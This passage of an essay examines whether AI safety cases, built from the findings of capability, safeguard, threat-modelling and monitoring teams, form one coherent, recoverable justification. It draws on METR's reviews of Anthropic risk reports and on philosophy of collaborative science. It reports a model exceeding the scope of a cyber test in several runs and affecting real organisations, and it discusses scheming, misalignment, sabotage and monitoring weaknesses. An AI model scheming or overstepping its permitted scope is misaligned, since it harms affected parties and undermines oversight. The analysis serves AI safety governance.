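# Coherent justification of AI safety cases built from several teams' evaluations

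## What is a safety case, and what would make its justification coherent?

A safety case is a document in which a developer or operator argues, step by step and from evidence, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment for decades, and some AI developers now write them for their most capable models. The evidence for such a model usually comes from several groups. One measures what the model can do, another attacks its safeguards, another estimates how much harm could follow, and each understands mainly its own part. It is an open question whether the finished document contains a single justification that somebody could set out and defend in full.

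The definition that most authors repeat comes from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, which asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case (quoted in Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that neither test results alone nor a checklist of good practices meets this definition. The case must include an argument for why the results are enough to show an acceptable outcome, and reviewers presume the system unsafe until they have that argument.

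### Where safety cases came from

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a change in regulation, in which the regulator set goals instead of prescribing the means, and the operator had to argue that it had met them. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. But the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 warned that a safety case can become mere paperwork, and Habli and colleagues concede that industries have adopted the method because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

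AI developers came to safety cases for a somewhat different reason. While models were weak, a developer could argue from capability tests alone that its model was unable to cause the harm in question. In 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expected that this would stop being enough, and that later arguments would have to combine experiments, theory, failed attacks by well-motivated testers and facts about the company. Someone then has to show how these different kinds of evidence together support a conclusion. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, complain that existing safeguard evaluations supply "a patchwork of evidence" that is hard to connect to real decisions.

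Companies have since written the idea into their rules. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case for external release once a model reaches a "critical capability level", a threshold of dangerous ability. One such threshold concerns cyber attacks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" for training runs. By November, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among its new processes.

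Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In older industries, engineers start the case while they are designing the system and maintain it until they retire the system. The AI literature mostly treats the case as something to produce when a finished model is up for release. This timing matters a good deal when several teams contribute, because they may finish their measurements before anyone has decided what argument the measurements should support.

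### The parts, and two ways of drawing them

The top claim of a safety case is the safety conclusion that the whole case has to support. The case breaks this claim down into narrower claims until each is specific enough to assess with evidence such as test results, audits, proofs and expert judgements. A warrant is the stated reason why a piece of evidence, or a lower claim, supports the claim above it. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a warrant.

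Google DeepMind, for example, published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developers do not share). The evidence was a set of tests of the model's stealth and of its awareness of its own situation. The warrant was that a model would need both abilities, at a sufficient level, to do severe harm. This rested partly on the premise that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot do such harm. Six outside reviewers, reporting in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), countered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth. This example is a defeater for the warrant, so the test results support the top claim less well, though they may still be sound.

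Authors often draw a case as a diagram, and two notations are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six elements. Goals are claims, strategies describe the inference from lower goals to a higher one, and solutions refer to evidence; contexts, assumptions and justifications carry the background. Two kinds of link join them, "SupportedBy" and "InContextOf". Here is a small fragment in words, for an imaginary model M:

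- Goal 1: M's safeguards stop most attempts by novices to misuse M for serious cyber attacks.
- Context, attached to goal 1: a novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.
- Strategy, supporting goal 1: argue from the failure of a red team, meaning testers whom the developer pays to defeat the safeguards.
- Assumption, attached to the strategy: the released product will have the safeguards that the red team faced.
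- Goal 2, supporting the strategy: the red team obtained few useful answers to a fixed set of harmful requests. Its solution is the red team's report.
- Goal 3, supporting the strategy: the red team's members are more skilled than novices and had good reason to try hard. Its solution is a file on their experience and pay.

The other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has fewer parts. Adelard, the company that developed it, defines a claim in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* as a statement that can be assessed as true or false, an argument as a description of the approach to supporting the claim, and evidence as a reference to the supporting material. In CAE, goals 1 and 2 become a claim and its sub-claim, the report becomes evidence, and the strategy becomes what *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls a substitution argument. Here,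 the red team's failure stands in for the failure of real attackers. Goal 3 and the assumption become side-claims, which state the conditions under which the substitution is fair. Goemans and colleagues also include defeaters in the diagram. One for this fragment would be that somebody has published a new way around the safeguards since the red team finished.

The warrant is the easiest part to leave out. GSN allows a goal to rest directly on other goals with no strategy between them, and Adelard treats the argument node as optional where the approach is straightforward or the intended audience knows it well. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template by Goemans and colleagues for this omission, because its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyber attacks rests directly on evidence with no argument in between. Their criticism seems right, since that claim is not straightforward.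 The omission is riskier when several teams contribute, because a step that is obvious to one team may be unclear to another. Neither notation makes up for a missing warrant. The Safety-Critical Systems Club itself warns that drawing an argument in GSN documents what the author asserts but does not establish that it is true.

### Model M and its four teams

Suppose that a fictional developer wants to release M to the public. The top claim of its safety case is that releasing M with its safeguards adds little risk of serious cyber attacks. The word "adds" makes this a comparison. Clymer and colleagues treat the quantity of interest as the expected harm with the model available minus the expected harm without it, and the top claim for M is best read that way too. Four evaluation teams, a term that covers any group inside or outside the developer that supplies a finding, each contribute a claim:

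- The capability team finds that M's ability to help with serious attacks is limited.
- The safeguards team finds that the safeguards stop most misuse.
- The threat-modelling team, which studies who might attack and how, finds that if M's ability is limited and the safeguards stop most misuse, the added risk is small.
- The monitoring team finds that it quickly catches the misuse that gets through.

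The integrator, who may be one person or a small group, assembles these into a single case.

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that divides the work in a similar way. Threat modellers write harmful requests, a red team tries to get them answered, and an "uplift model" converts the red team's hours into an estimate of risk. The developer commits to correcting the deployment within about a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold. But they grant from the start that the developer's AI would be dangerous without safeguards. M's case relies on both limited ability and safeguards, so it has more parts that must fit together.

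One of those connections is already unclear. The first three claims logically imply the top claim without the monitoring team's finding. Perhaps that finding is an extra layer of protection in case the safeguards turn out weaker than the tests suggested. Or perhaps the threat modellers assumed prompt detection when they judged the added risk small, in which case their finding should have read "if M's ability is limited, the safeguards stop most misuse *and* the developer catches the rest quickly". The two readings give different safety cases, because if monitoring fails after release, the top claim is still supported on the first reading but not on the second. Only the threat modellers know which reading is correct, and the integrator has to think to ask them.

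### Three tests

M's case has a single reconstructable justification when it meets three conditions. They can fail separately, so it helps to name each one.

A safety case passes the consistency test if its parts agree with one another and use terms in the same way. It passes the support test if the parts together support the top claim through stated warrants. Here, a case is coherent if it passes both tests. A case passes the recovery test if a competent reader could recover each step from the record and defend it against a challenge.

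Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose checks that match these three tests fairly closely. They ask reviewers to look for contradictions between parts, for evidence that helps one part while weakening another, and for terms that mean one thing to safety engineers and another to security specialists. They check the logic separately, both as it stands and after a search for defeaters. Readers meet their standard if they can "reconstruct, explain, and defend" a part of the case themselves. The paper also distinguishes coherence from what it calls tethering, the anchoring of the argument in evidence and fact. A coherent case can still rest on a botched experiment, which none of the three tests would detect.

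The justification of a safety case should be a single body of reasoning, available in the record, that connects all the claims, up to the top-level one. A weaker condition requires only that each team be justified in its own claim, so that for each claim, somebody has a good justification. A developer that hires careful people will meet the weaker condition more or less automatically, and M's case can meet it while failing any of the tests.

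The case for M is inconsistent because the teams use "M" for different systems. The capability team tested a bare model that answers questions, while the safeguards team attacked the product, which will let the model browse the web and run code. The threat modellers read "M's ability is limited" as a statement about the product, so the case appears to hold even though the claim was tested only on the bare model. No team made a mistake in its own work. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case found a similar ambiguity. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model with its memory, tools and guardrails. They also found no definition of "severe harm" and had to supply their own (more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, from a single incident).

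Outright conflicts between teams' findings can also go unnoticed. Suppose the monitoring team ran a trial with a few thousand users and caught 40 accounts that had obtained working attack code, each within an hour. This is good evidence that the team catches misuse quickly, but it is also evidence that the safeguards let 40 accounts through and that M can write attack code. If the safeguards team never sees the trial, its own finding is still well justified by everything it knows, and the integrator includes both reports without noticing the conflict.

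Even if every team means the same thing by every word and no finding counts against another, the top claim can still lack support. The threat modellers studied novices because novices have the most to gain from a capable assistant, but the top claim covers all attackers. Experienced criminal groups might use M to do faster what they already know how to do. Every team's claim would then be true, but the top claim would not follow. A warrant might close the gap. In their template, Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the attack scenarios that demand the least sophistication, since a system that cannot enable even those is unlikely to be a serious danger elsewhere. That reasoning looks doubtful for M, because partial help that is useless to a novice may save an expert weeks. But reviewers can challenge a warrant if it is written down. Nobody wrote one for M, and no team is responsible for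 justifying the step from novices to all attackers.

Support can also be circular. For example, the capability team might cut its testing short because the safeguards would catch whatever it missed, while the safeguards team hires a modest red team because M's ability is known to be limited. Each team relies in good faith on the other's finding. GSN does not allow a goal to support itself, directly or indirectly, but that rule covers only links drawn in the diagram, which seldom shows why a team chose its level of effort.

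The recovery test is the hardest to pass. Suppose the terms are fixed, the warrants are stated, and the threat modellers' claim rests on a panel of eight specialists who met for two days and judged the added risk small. The specialists may have had excellent reasons, but the record contains only their ratings, not their discussion. Neither a reader nor the integrator who has to sign the case can find out whether the verdict would survive if the safeguards stopped 80 per cent of misuse instead of 95 per cent. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues does much better because its inputs are explicit, so a reader can change one and see how the estimate changes. But those inputs include the surveyed judgements of threat-modelling experts, so the estimate still rests partly on expert opinion.

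Barrett and colleagues accept that a decision-maker will rarely reconstruct every argument personally. They allow "warranted deference", in which she relies on a part she cannot reconstruct, provided that she understands its role and states why she trusts the people who produced it. M's integrator could write such a statement for the eight specialists, describing their experience and past record. This would make the case more transparent and show readers where the integrator relies on trust rather than understanding, but the specialists' reasoning would still be missing from the record.

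## How do separate teams contribute to AI safety decisions today?

Most of the findings used in a release decision come from the developer's own staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build the most capable models, describes a two-stage process. Internal teams first measure a model's dangerous capabilities. If the model crosses a threshold, they then test its safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside groups can contribute to both stages. Many of them publish under their own names, so their work shows most clearly how developers combine separate findings.

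### How outside findings reach a release decision

With each major model, developers publish a system card, a document that describes the model and its safety tests. Some cards include a section on an outside group's evaluation. The card for OpenAI's GPT-5 covers one by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. METR accepts no payment for this work, though the companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also published its own report on GPT-5 with some material removed. Sato, who works at METR, said the report left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR sent to OpenAI on August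 1, 2025, six days before the model's release. Sato said that none of the omissions affected METR's conclusions.

Such evaluations are now fairly routine. In 2026, METR published summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But an integrator can easily misuse the results. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, for its "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate as at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, so METR calls measurements in this range unstable. A result like this gives a lower limit on what a model can do. The capability team for model M needs an upper limit, which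 a METR score copied into its part of the case would not provide.

Government institutes test models too. The American and British institutes ran joint tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before those models came out. More recently, the UK's AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to measure its cyber capabilities, with internet access and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. A capability test had therefore produced evidence about the model's conduct, which matters to a different claim and a different team. AISI reported the incident on August 4, and Anthropic published its analysis of what the runs revealed about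 the model's alignment on October 23, alongside an independent report. In M's case, the integrator would be responsible for connecting such a finding to the claim it affects, and could do so if they read the capability team's logs as well as its scores.

Few rules require developers to involve outsiders. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or an early search found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties and to report how far third parties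 were involved in assessing a new model. A developer could apparently meet the reporting requirement by stating that no third parties were involved. Neither the code nor the law requires an outsider to check the argument that joins the findings.

Company policies provide limited support for outside review. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing severe risks, Anthropic says it aims to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review of its risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the whole policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time.

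### New evidence and checks on the argument

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by function into robustness, supplementation and confirmation. In robustness work, assessors produce new evidence by using methods they choose themselves or by attacking the safeguards as a malicious user would. Supplementation also produces new evidence, but the outsiders act as extra staff. They might design a test in a specialised or classified field where the developer lacks expertise, and the results go into the developer's own assessment.

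Confirmation is mostly a check on work that the developer has already done, and the Forum divides it further:

- In replication, assessors run the developer's tests again. They get new data, but on an old question. They may find coding errors, or that small changes to a prompt alter the score.
- In a methodology review, they ask whether a test measures what the developer thinks it does. A hacking exercise, for instance, might test puzzle-solving more than real offensive skill. In the language of safety cases, they are examining a warrant.
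- In a holistic review, they follow the reasoning from the evidence to the final conclusion. The Forum puts safety-case analysis here, and the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case belongs here too. Common flaws include circular arguments and treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

Assessors who replicated the capability team's tests on M would get the same scores on the same bare model and have no reason to suspect a problem. A methodology reviewer might ask why the team had not tested the product with its browsing and coding tools. But someone has to read both teams' reports to see that "M" means something different in each, and only a holistic review requires this. The Forum also lists the weaknesses of holistic reviews. Reviewers work from documents, which describe the safeguards as designed and not necessarily as they operate, and different reviewers may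 reach different verdicts. They are unlikely to find a new way around the safeguards just by reading.

Some evaluators think that checking arguments is premature. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outside groups do something closer to ordinary science, forming hypotheses about risk and finding inventive ways to test them. This seems right for loss of control, where there is no agreed way to measure the danger, but less convincing for M, because the claims in M's case are specific enough to check. With more evidence from each team, the integrator would still not know whether the threat modellers had assumed prompt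 detection.

### The same conclusion for different reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is probably the most detailed public example of a developer arguing for a safety conclusion and an outsider examining the argument. One section covers misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, and supported this with eight numbered claims, several of which have sub-claims.

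In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

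Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or the alignment training. The table compares the two lines of reasoning on the points where both are clear.

| Part of the argument | Anthropic's claim | View of Jurkovic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (claim 1) | Limited capabilities are the main reason to think the risk low |
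| Alignment | Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely (claim 3) | The report is "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
| Safeguards | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment (claim 5), and are somewhat likely to do so if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive (claim 6) | Monitoring looks weaker than the public evidence suggests |

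Anthropic's argument has several layers. If claim 1 were false and a model could act covertly, the company could still say that the model probably had no harmful aims and that the safeguards would probably stop it. Anthropic bases the claim about alignment on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained these models, and a direct assessment of their alignment. The METR researchers accepted the conclusion but put little weight on the later layers, so in their view a jump in capability would remove most of the reason for calling the risk low.

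So the two chains give different advice about the next model. A release committee that accepts Anthropic's reasoning can carry much of the case over, because the training methods and the safeguards may not have changed. A committee that accepts METR's has to start again whenever capabilities improve noticeably. Writing "METR agrees" in the record would hide this difference. (Whether agreement of this kind can justify the conclusion for the group as a whole is a separate problem, and philosophers have worked on it.)

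Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods would detect a higher level of risk. This is arguably their most serious criticism, because if a test would give much the same result whether the danger was low or moderate, passing it is weak evidence, however carefully the developer ran it.

METR (2026) had followed the same pattern earlier, when it reviewed a different section of Anthropic's February 2026 report. That section argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development. METR also accepted this conclusion, but said that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. That evidence included a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic's summary of it had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed because of evidence that came in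 after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public reports of the model automating a key field. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Jurkovic and colleagues based their low opinion of the monitoring partly on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Outside readers therefore cannot judge how bad the examples were or whether they were typical. The reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing from their review, but the withheld examples were in the document under review. A reader who saw only the public record would also think better of the monitoring than the reviewers did.

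METR's next project at Anthropic involved much deeper access and much heavier redactions. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. They saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and they interviewed employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

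Withheld data can change an estimate as well as hide the reasons for it. Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR estimated 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and explained that its figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The difference is small relative to the uncertainty, but Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That argument doesn't hold once the internal data points are included.

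METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. So a reader who obtained the missing numbers would still need to know how METR had weighed them. METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. This falls short of what Cotra calls evidence transparency, under which outsiders may have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions.

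Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a real dilemma, although Anthropic also had a financial interest in secrecy and was weeks away from selling shares to the public. A second outside team with the same access could test METR's interpretation without publishing the data. The public still could not reconstruct the reasoning, but the second review would show whether another competent reader reached the same view.

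Under the present terms, METR can tell readers where the gaps are. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. In that review, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had read both the private and public versions of the August report, and it told readers that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, which few outsiders could have worked out themselves.

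### Who assembles the case, and who signs it

A member of the developer's staff combines the teams' evaluations into a system card. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, until he resigned in 2026 over what he saw as the industry's lack of care. Mowshowitz quotes his account in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. An outside evaluator is responsible for its own section of a card but has no say over how the developer uses that section. Government institutes are in much the same position. AISI can publish what Mythos 5 did in 43 runs, but Anthropic decides how those results affect its own claims.

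In Anthropic's risk reports, the company again combines the evidence and writes the overall assessment. The August report also includes a review of the misalignment assessment by Claude, the company's own model. METR reviewed the misalignment and R&D sections separately, weeks apart and with very different access. Its agreement in both reviews is not a verdict on the whole report, which also covers chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints part of the board, can request an external review of the report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

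METR has also tried integrating evidence from several companies itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents inside these companies might start operating outside their developers' control. METR, an outside organisation, put its name to the joint assessment and stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the project was a pilot covering one month of internal use, and METR does not decide whether any of the four companies may release a model.

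Executives and boards make the decisions. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive, another senior officer, the board and the Trust must approve big advances in capability. Their approval authorises the company to go ahead, but it does not mean that any of them has followed the argument from the test results to the conclusion. No named person publicly vouches for that whole argument in any of these arrangements. If M's developer worked in the same way, its four teams would each answer for their own findings and its executives would answer for the release, but nobody would have to answer for the reasoning that connects the two.

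## Can anyone vouch for a result that many groups produced?

Large scientific collaborations face the same problem as M's developer. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone can answer for a result that no single person could have produced. John Hardwig began the debate with *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Epistemic dependence means relying on other people for beliefs whose evidence one does not have. Hardwig imagines an expert, A, who has evidence for a proposition p, and a layman, B, who has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. He argues that B is then rational to believe p, even if B could never understand A's evidence. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be.

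But B's reasons are about A, and they add nothing to the case for p. A chain of people who rely on one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence. So when M's integrator signs the safety case, the signature adds no support for the claim that M's ability is limited, because all of that support comes from the capability team's tests.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Engineers and physicists spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment, and some 50 physicists spent about another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups then searched more than two million photographs to find and measure 47 events involving charmed particles. After William Bugg, one of the authors, told him how the work was done, Hardwig concluded that many of the 99 would not know how the team had arrived at a given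 number in the article. Collaborations have since grown much larger. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed 5,154 authors. Habgood-Coote reports in *What's the Point of Authors?* that many of them had not read it and some had died, and proposes splitting authorship into separate roles.

Hardwig describes such cases as chains of knowers. In a simplified version, one person knows m, another knows n, and a third knows that p follows from m and n but relies on the other two for m and n. Hardwig thinks we must accept that p is known here, either by the third person "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only by the community. M's case has much the same structure, except that the threat modellers supply only the conditional and the integrator puts the pieces together.

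In Hardwig's chain, each person knows what they pass on. As Uygun Tunç (2023) summarises it in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, Hardwig's 1991 paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge*, holds that B has to trust A's competence and moral character. Trusting both is not enough if competent and honest people apply different standards without telling each other.

### The argument that nobody can vouch

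In medical ghostwriting, a drug company's writers may prepare a paper that academics then sign. Kukla (2012) argues in *Author TBD* that this differs only in degree from what medical researchers already accept, though most commentators treat it as a sharp breach of the rules of authorship. Kukla's reason is that a large trial's official authors often cannot answer for it either. According to *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, someone who answers for a paper must understand both its overall contribution and how each component works.

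Kukla calls research "radically collaborative" when specialists in different fields and places share the work without central control. As an example, Kukla cites a 2011 issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* with five original research articles, each by 6 to 27 authors. Most of these authors wrote on behalf of larger groups, and the appendices named hundreds more people.

Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Kukla developed the argument in *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014). It has four premises:

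1. Specialists at many sites share the work, and none of them understands or controls all of it.
2. Each of them makes choices of method that the evidence does not settle. These choices involve inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.
3. The specialists weigh that risk by their own values and interests, which differ.
4. Nobody can later recover those choices, or the reasons for them, from the result.

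In *Group Accountability Versus Justified Belief* (2015), her reply to Kukla, the philosopher Karyn Freedman quotes a passage concluding that this seems to undermine the possibility that anyone can vouch for "a coherent justificatory story" about how the study was designed and how it led to its results.

Heather Douglas, whom *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes, compares an emergency room with a court, which helps explain the premise about inductive risk. Doctors who see possible heart attacks accept many false alarms to miss as few real cases as they can. Courts accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid convicting innocent people. Even if the error rates were identical in the two settings, we would expect different decisions because the errors have different consequences. No amount of evidence about chest pain can show how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed heart attack.

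Suppose that forty hospitals test a new painkiller, and some patients have chest pain that might be a small heart attack. A doctor who mainly worries about missing side effects records a heart attack, while another, who worries more about rejecting a useful drug, records indigestion. A statistician with different concerns decides how to treat patients who stopped coming to appointments. Each choice is defensible, but the published heart attack rate now reflects a mixture of standards that nobody chose and that readers cannot separate.

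The trial's conclusion may still be right. If the doctors do not know who received the drug, each one's leaning should affect the treated patients and the comparison group about equally. M's safety case lacks this protection, because its four findings feed into one argument and nothing makes their leanings cancel out.

The claim that the choices cannot be recovered is the strongest of the four and probably the most doubtful. Kukla (2012) writes that the values behind a project may lie so deep that they are "impossible to retrieve". This is plausible for climate models, because different groups have written and revised their components over decades, and each group decided which features of the climate its component should reproduce best. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* argues more generally that some sciences use models whose development can no longer be retraced, so nobody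 can responsibly answer for the models or for research based on them.

In Hardwig's example of a physics experiment, somebody could give a good justification for each step, but no one person could give them all, so the result fails the recovery test for any single reader. If Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla are right, a joint result may also fail the consistency and support tests, and nobody would be able to find out.

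### Prony's tables

Dividing work among many people does not by itself cause this problem. Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla contrast modern collaborations with a project led by the French engineer Gaspard de Prony in the 1790s to produce a huge set of mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into starting values and instructions, and several dozen people filled in the tables by adding and subtracting. These workers did not need to understand the formulas, but the people at the top could explain how the project produced each number.

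Besides central control, Prony had the advantage of working with sums, which have right answers. His workers never had to decide whether one kind of error was worse than another, and anyone who doubted a column could add it up again. Multi-site medical trials, high-energy physics and climate modelling leave room for judgement at every level. BSPS's *Against Authorship* describes multi-site trials and high-energy physics as cases with "no unified perspective" from which to justify the claims.

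The three examples don't support the argument equally well, though. By strict convention, high-energy physicists require a signal of five standard deviations to claim a discovery, so individual teams have less freedom over the most important threshold. Medical trials have a written protocol that fixes many choices in advance. Climate modelling fits the argument best, because much of the relevant judgement went into code before anyone planned the study that now uses it. It matters which choices somebody fixed centrally and whether they did so before the work began.

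### A model of the collaboration

As a remedy, Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla propose a "social model", a description of the collaboration itself. They take the idea from the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who argued in *Models of Data* (1962) that scientists compare a theory with raw observations through a hierarchy of models. A model of the experiment sets out what the theory implies for a particular experimental design, and a model of the data puts the observations into a form suitable for comparison. At the bottom are conditions, such as noise and lighting, that experimenters control without any formal theory.

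Just as a reader needs a model of the experiment to see how the data bear on the theory, a reader of a joint result needs a model of the collaboration to see how the contributors' decisions bear on the result. The three authors accept that the participants' values are messy, often in conflict and impossible to remove, so they want this social model to include those values and interests and show how they affected the methods and findings.

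An organisation chart would not do this. For M, the social model would have to record at least:

- who made each important choice of method, and what alternatives they rejected
- which error they most wanted to avoid, and any deadline, contract or past embarrassment that influenced them
- how far the finding would change under the rejected alternatives
- which other teams relied on the finding, and what they took it to mean

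The entry about motives is the least reliable, because people are not always aware of their own motives and they revise their reasons afterwards. A team that stopped testing early because of a release date may sincerely remember stopping because the results had settled. The entry about alternatives is more useful, because a sceptic can check it without trusting anyone's account of their motives. If M would have failed under a slightly stricter scoring rule, that matters whatever the team's reasons were.

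Whoever writes the social model also has interests, which is a good reason to have someone outside the four teams check at least the entries that could change the conclusion.

### Justified belief and collective production

Freedman accepts that large collaborations have an accountability problem but denies that it threatens justified belief. On her theory, how much evidence people need before believing p depends on how much p matters to them. Kukla objected that this leads to a regress. If you tell me that p, I set my standard of evidence by my interests, but you set yours by your own, and so did whoever told you, and so on.

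Freedman replies with the example of a devoted Roger Federer fan who overhears a stranger in a shop saying that Federer has lost a match. She cares a lot, so she phones her partner, who confirms it. Freedman holds that the fan's belief is now justified, even if the stranger was repeating a careless rumour and the partner was playing a joke. The fan would be unlucky, but she would have met the standard set by her own interests.

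By the same reasoning, M's integrator could be justified in believing the top claim even if one of the teams had been careless, but that justification would not protect anyone the release might harm. Freedman also thinks that somebody's word is enough only when little is at stake, and a public release that might lead to serious cyber attacks has high stakes. The integrator would therefore need evidence that each team is reliable, including evidence about how it set its threshold, and this is the information that Kukla expects to disappear.

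Freedman leaves open who is accountable for a whole study. Research bodies give a modest answer. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (2026) recommends that all authors answer for their own contributions, and that at least some of them ensure that questions about any part are investigated and resolved. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* argues that a similar rule for medical journals demands too little, because being able to arrange a check falls far short of being able to answer for the work. An integrator could meet the recommended standard for M without understanding any of the four findings.

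Uygun Tunç tackles Hardwig's choice between vicarious knowledge and a community that knows. On the second option, it could turn out that no human being learned anything from the experiments that confirmed the Higgs boson, which Uygun Tunç finds absurd. The way out is to separate producing knowledge from possessing it. A collaboration produces the evidence, and individual members can then know the result, even though none of them could have produced it. A member knows p in this way if:

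- the joint research process is reliable for establishing p
- she understands how the findings bear on p
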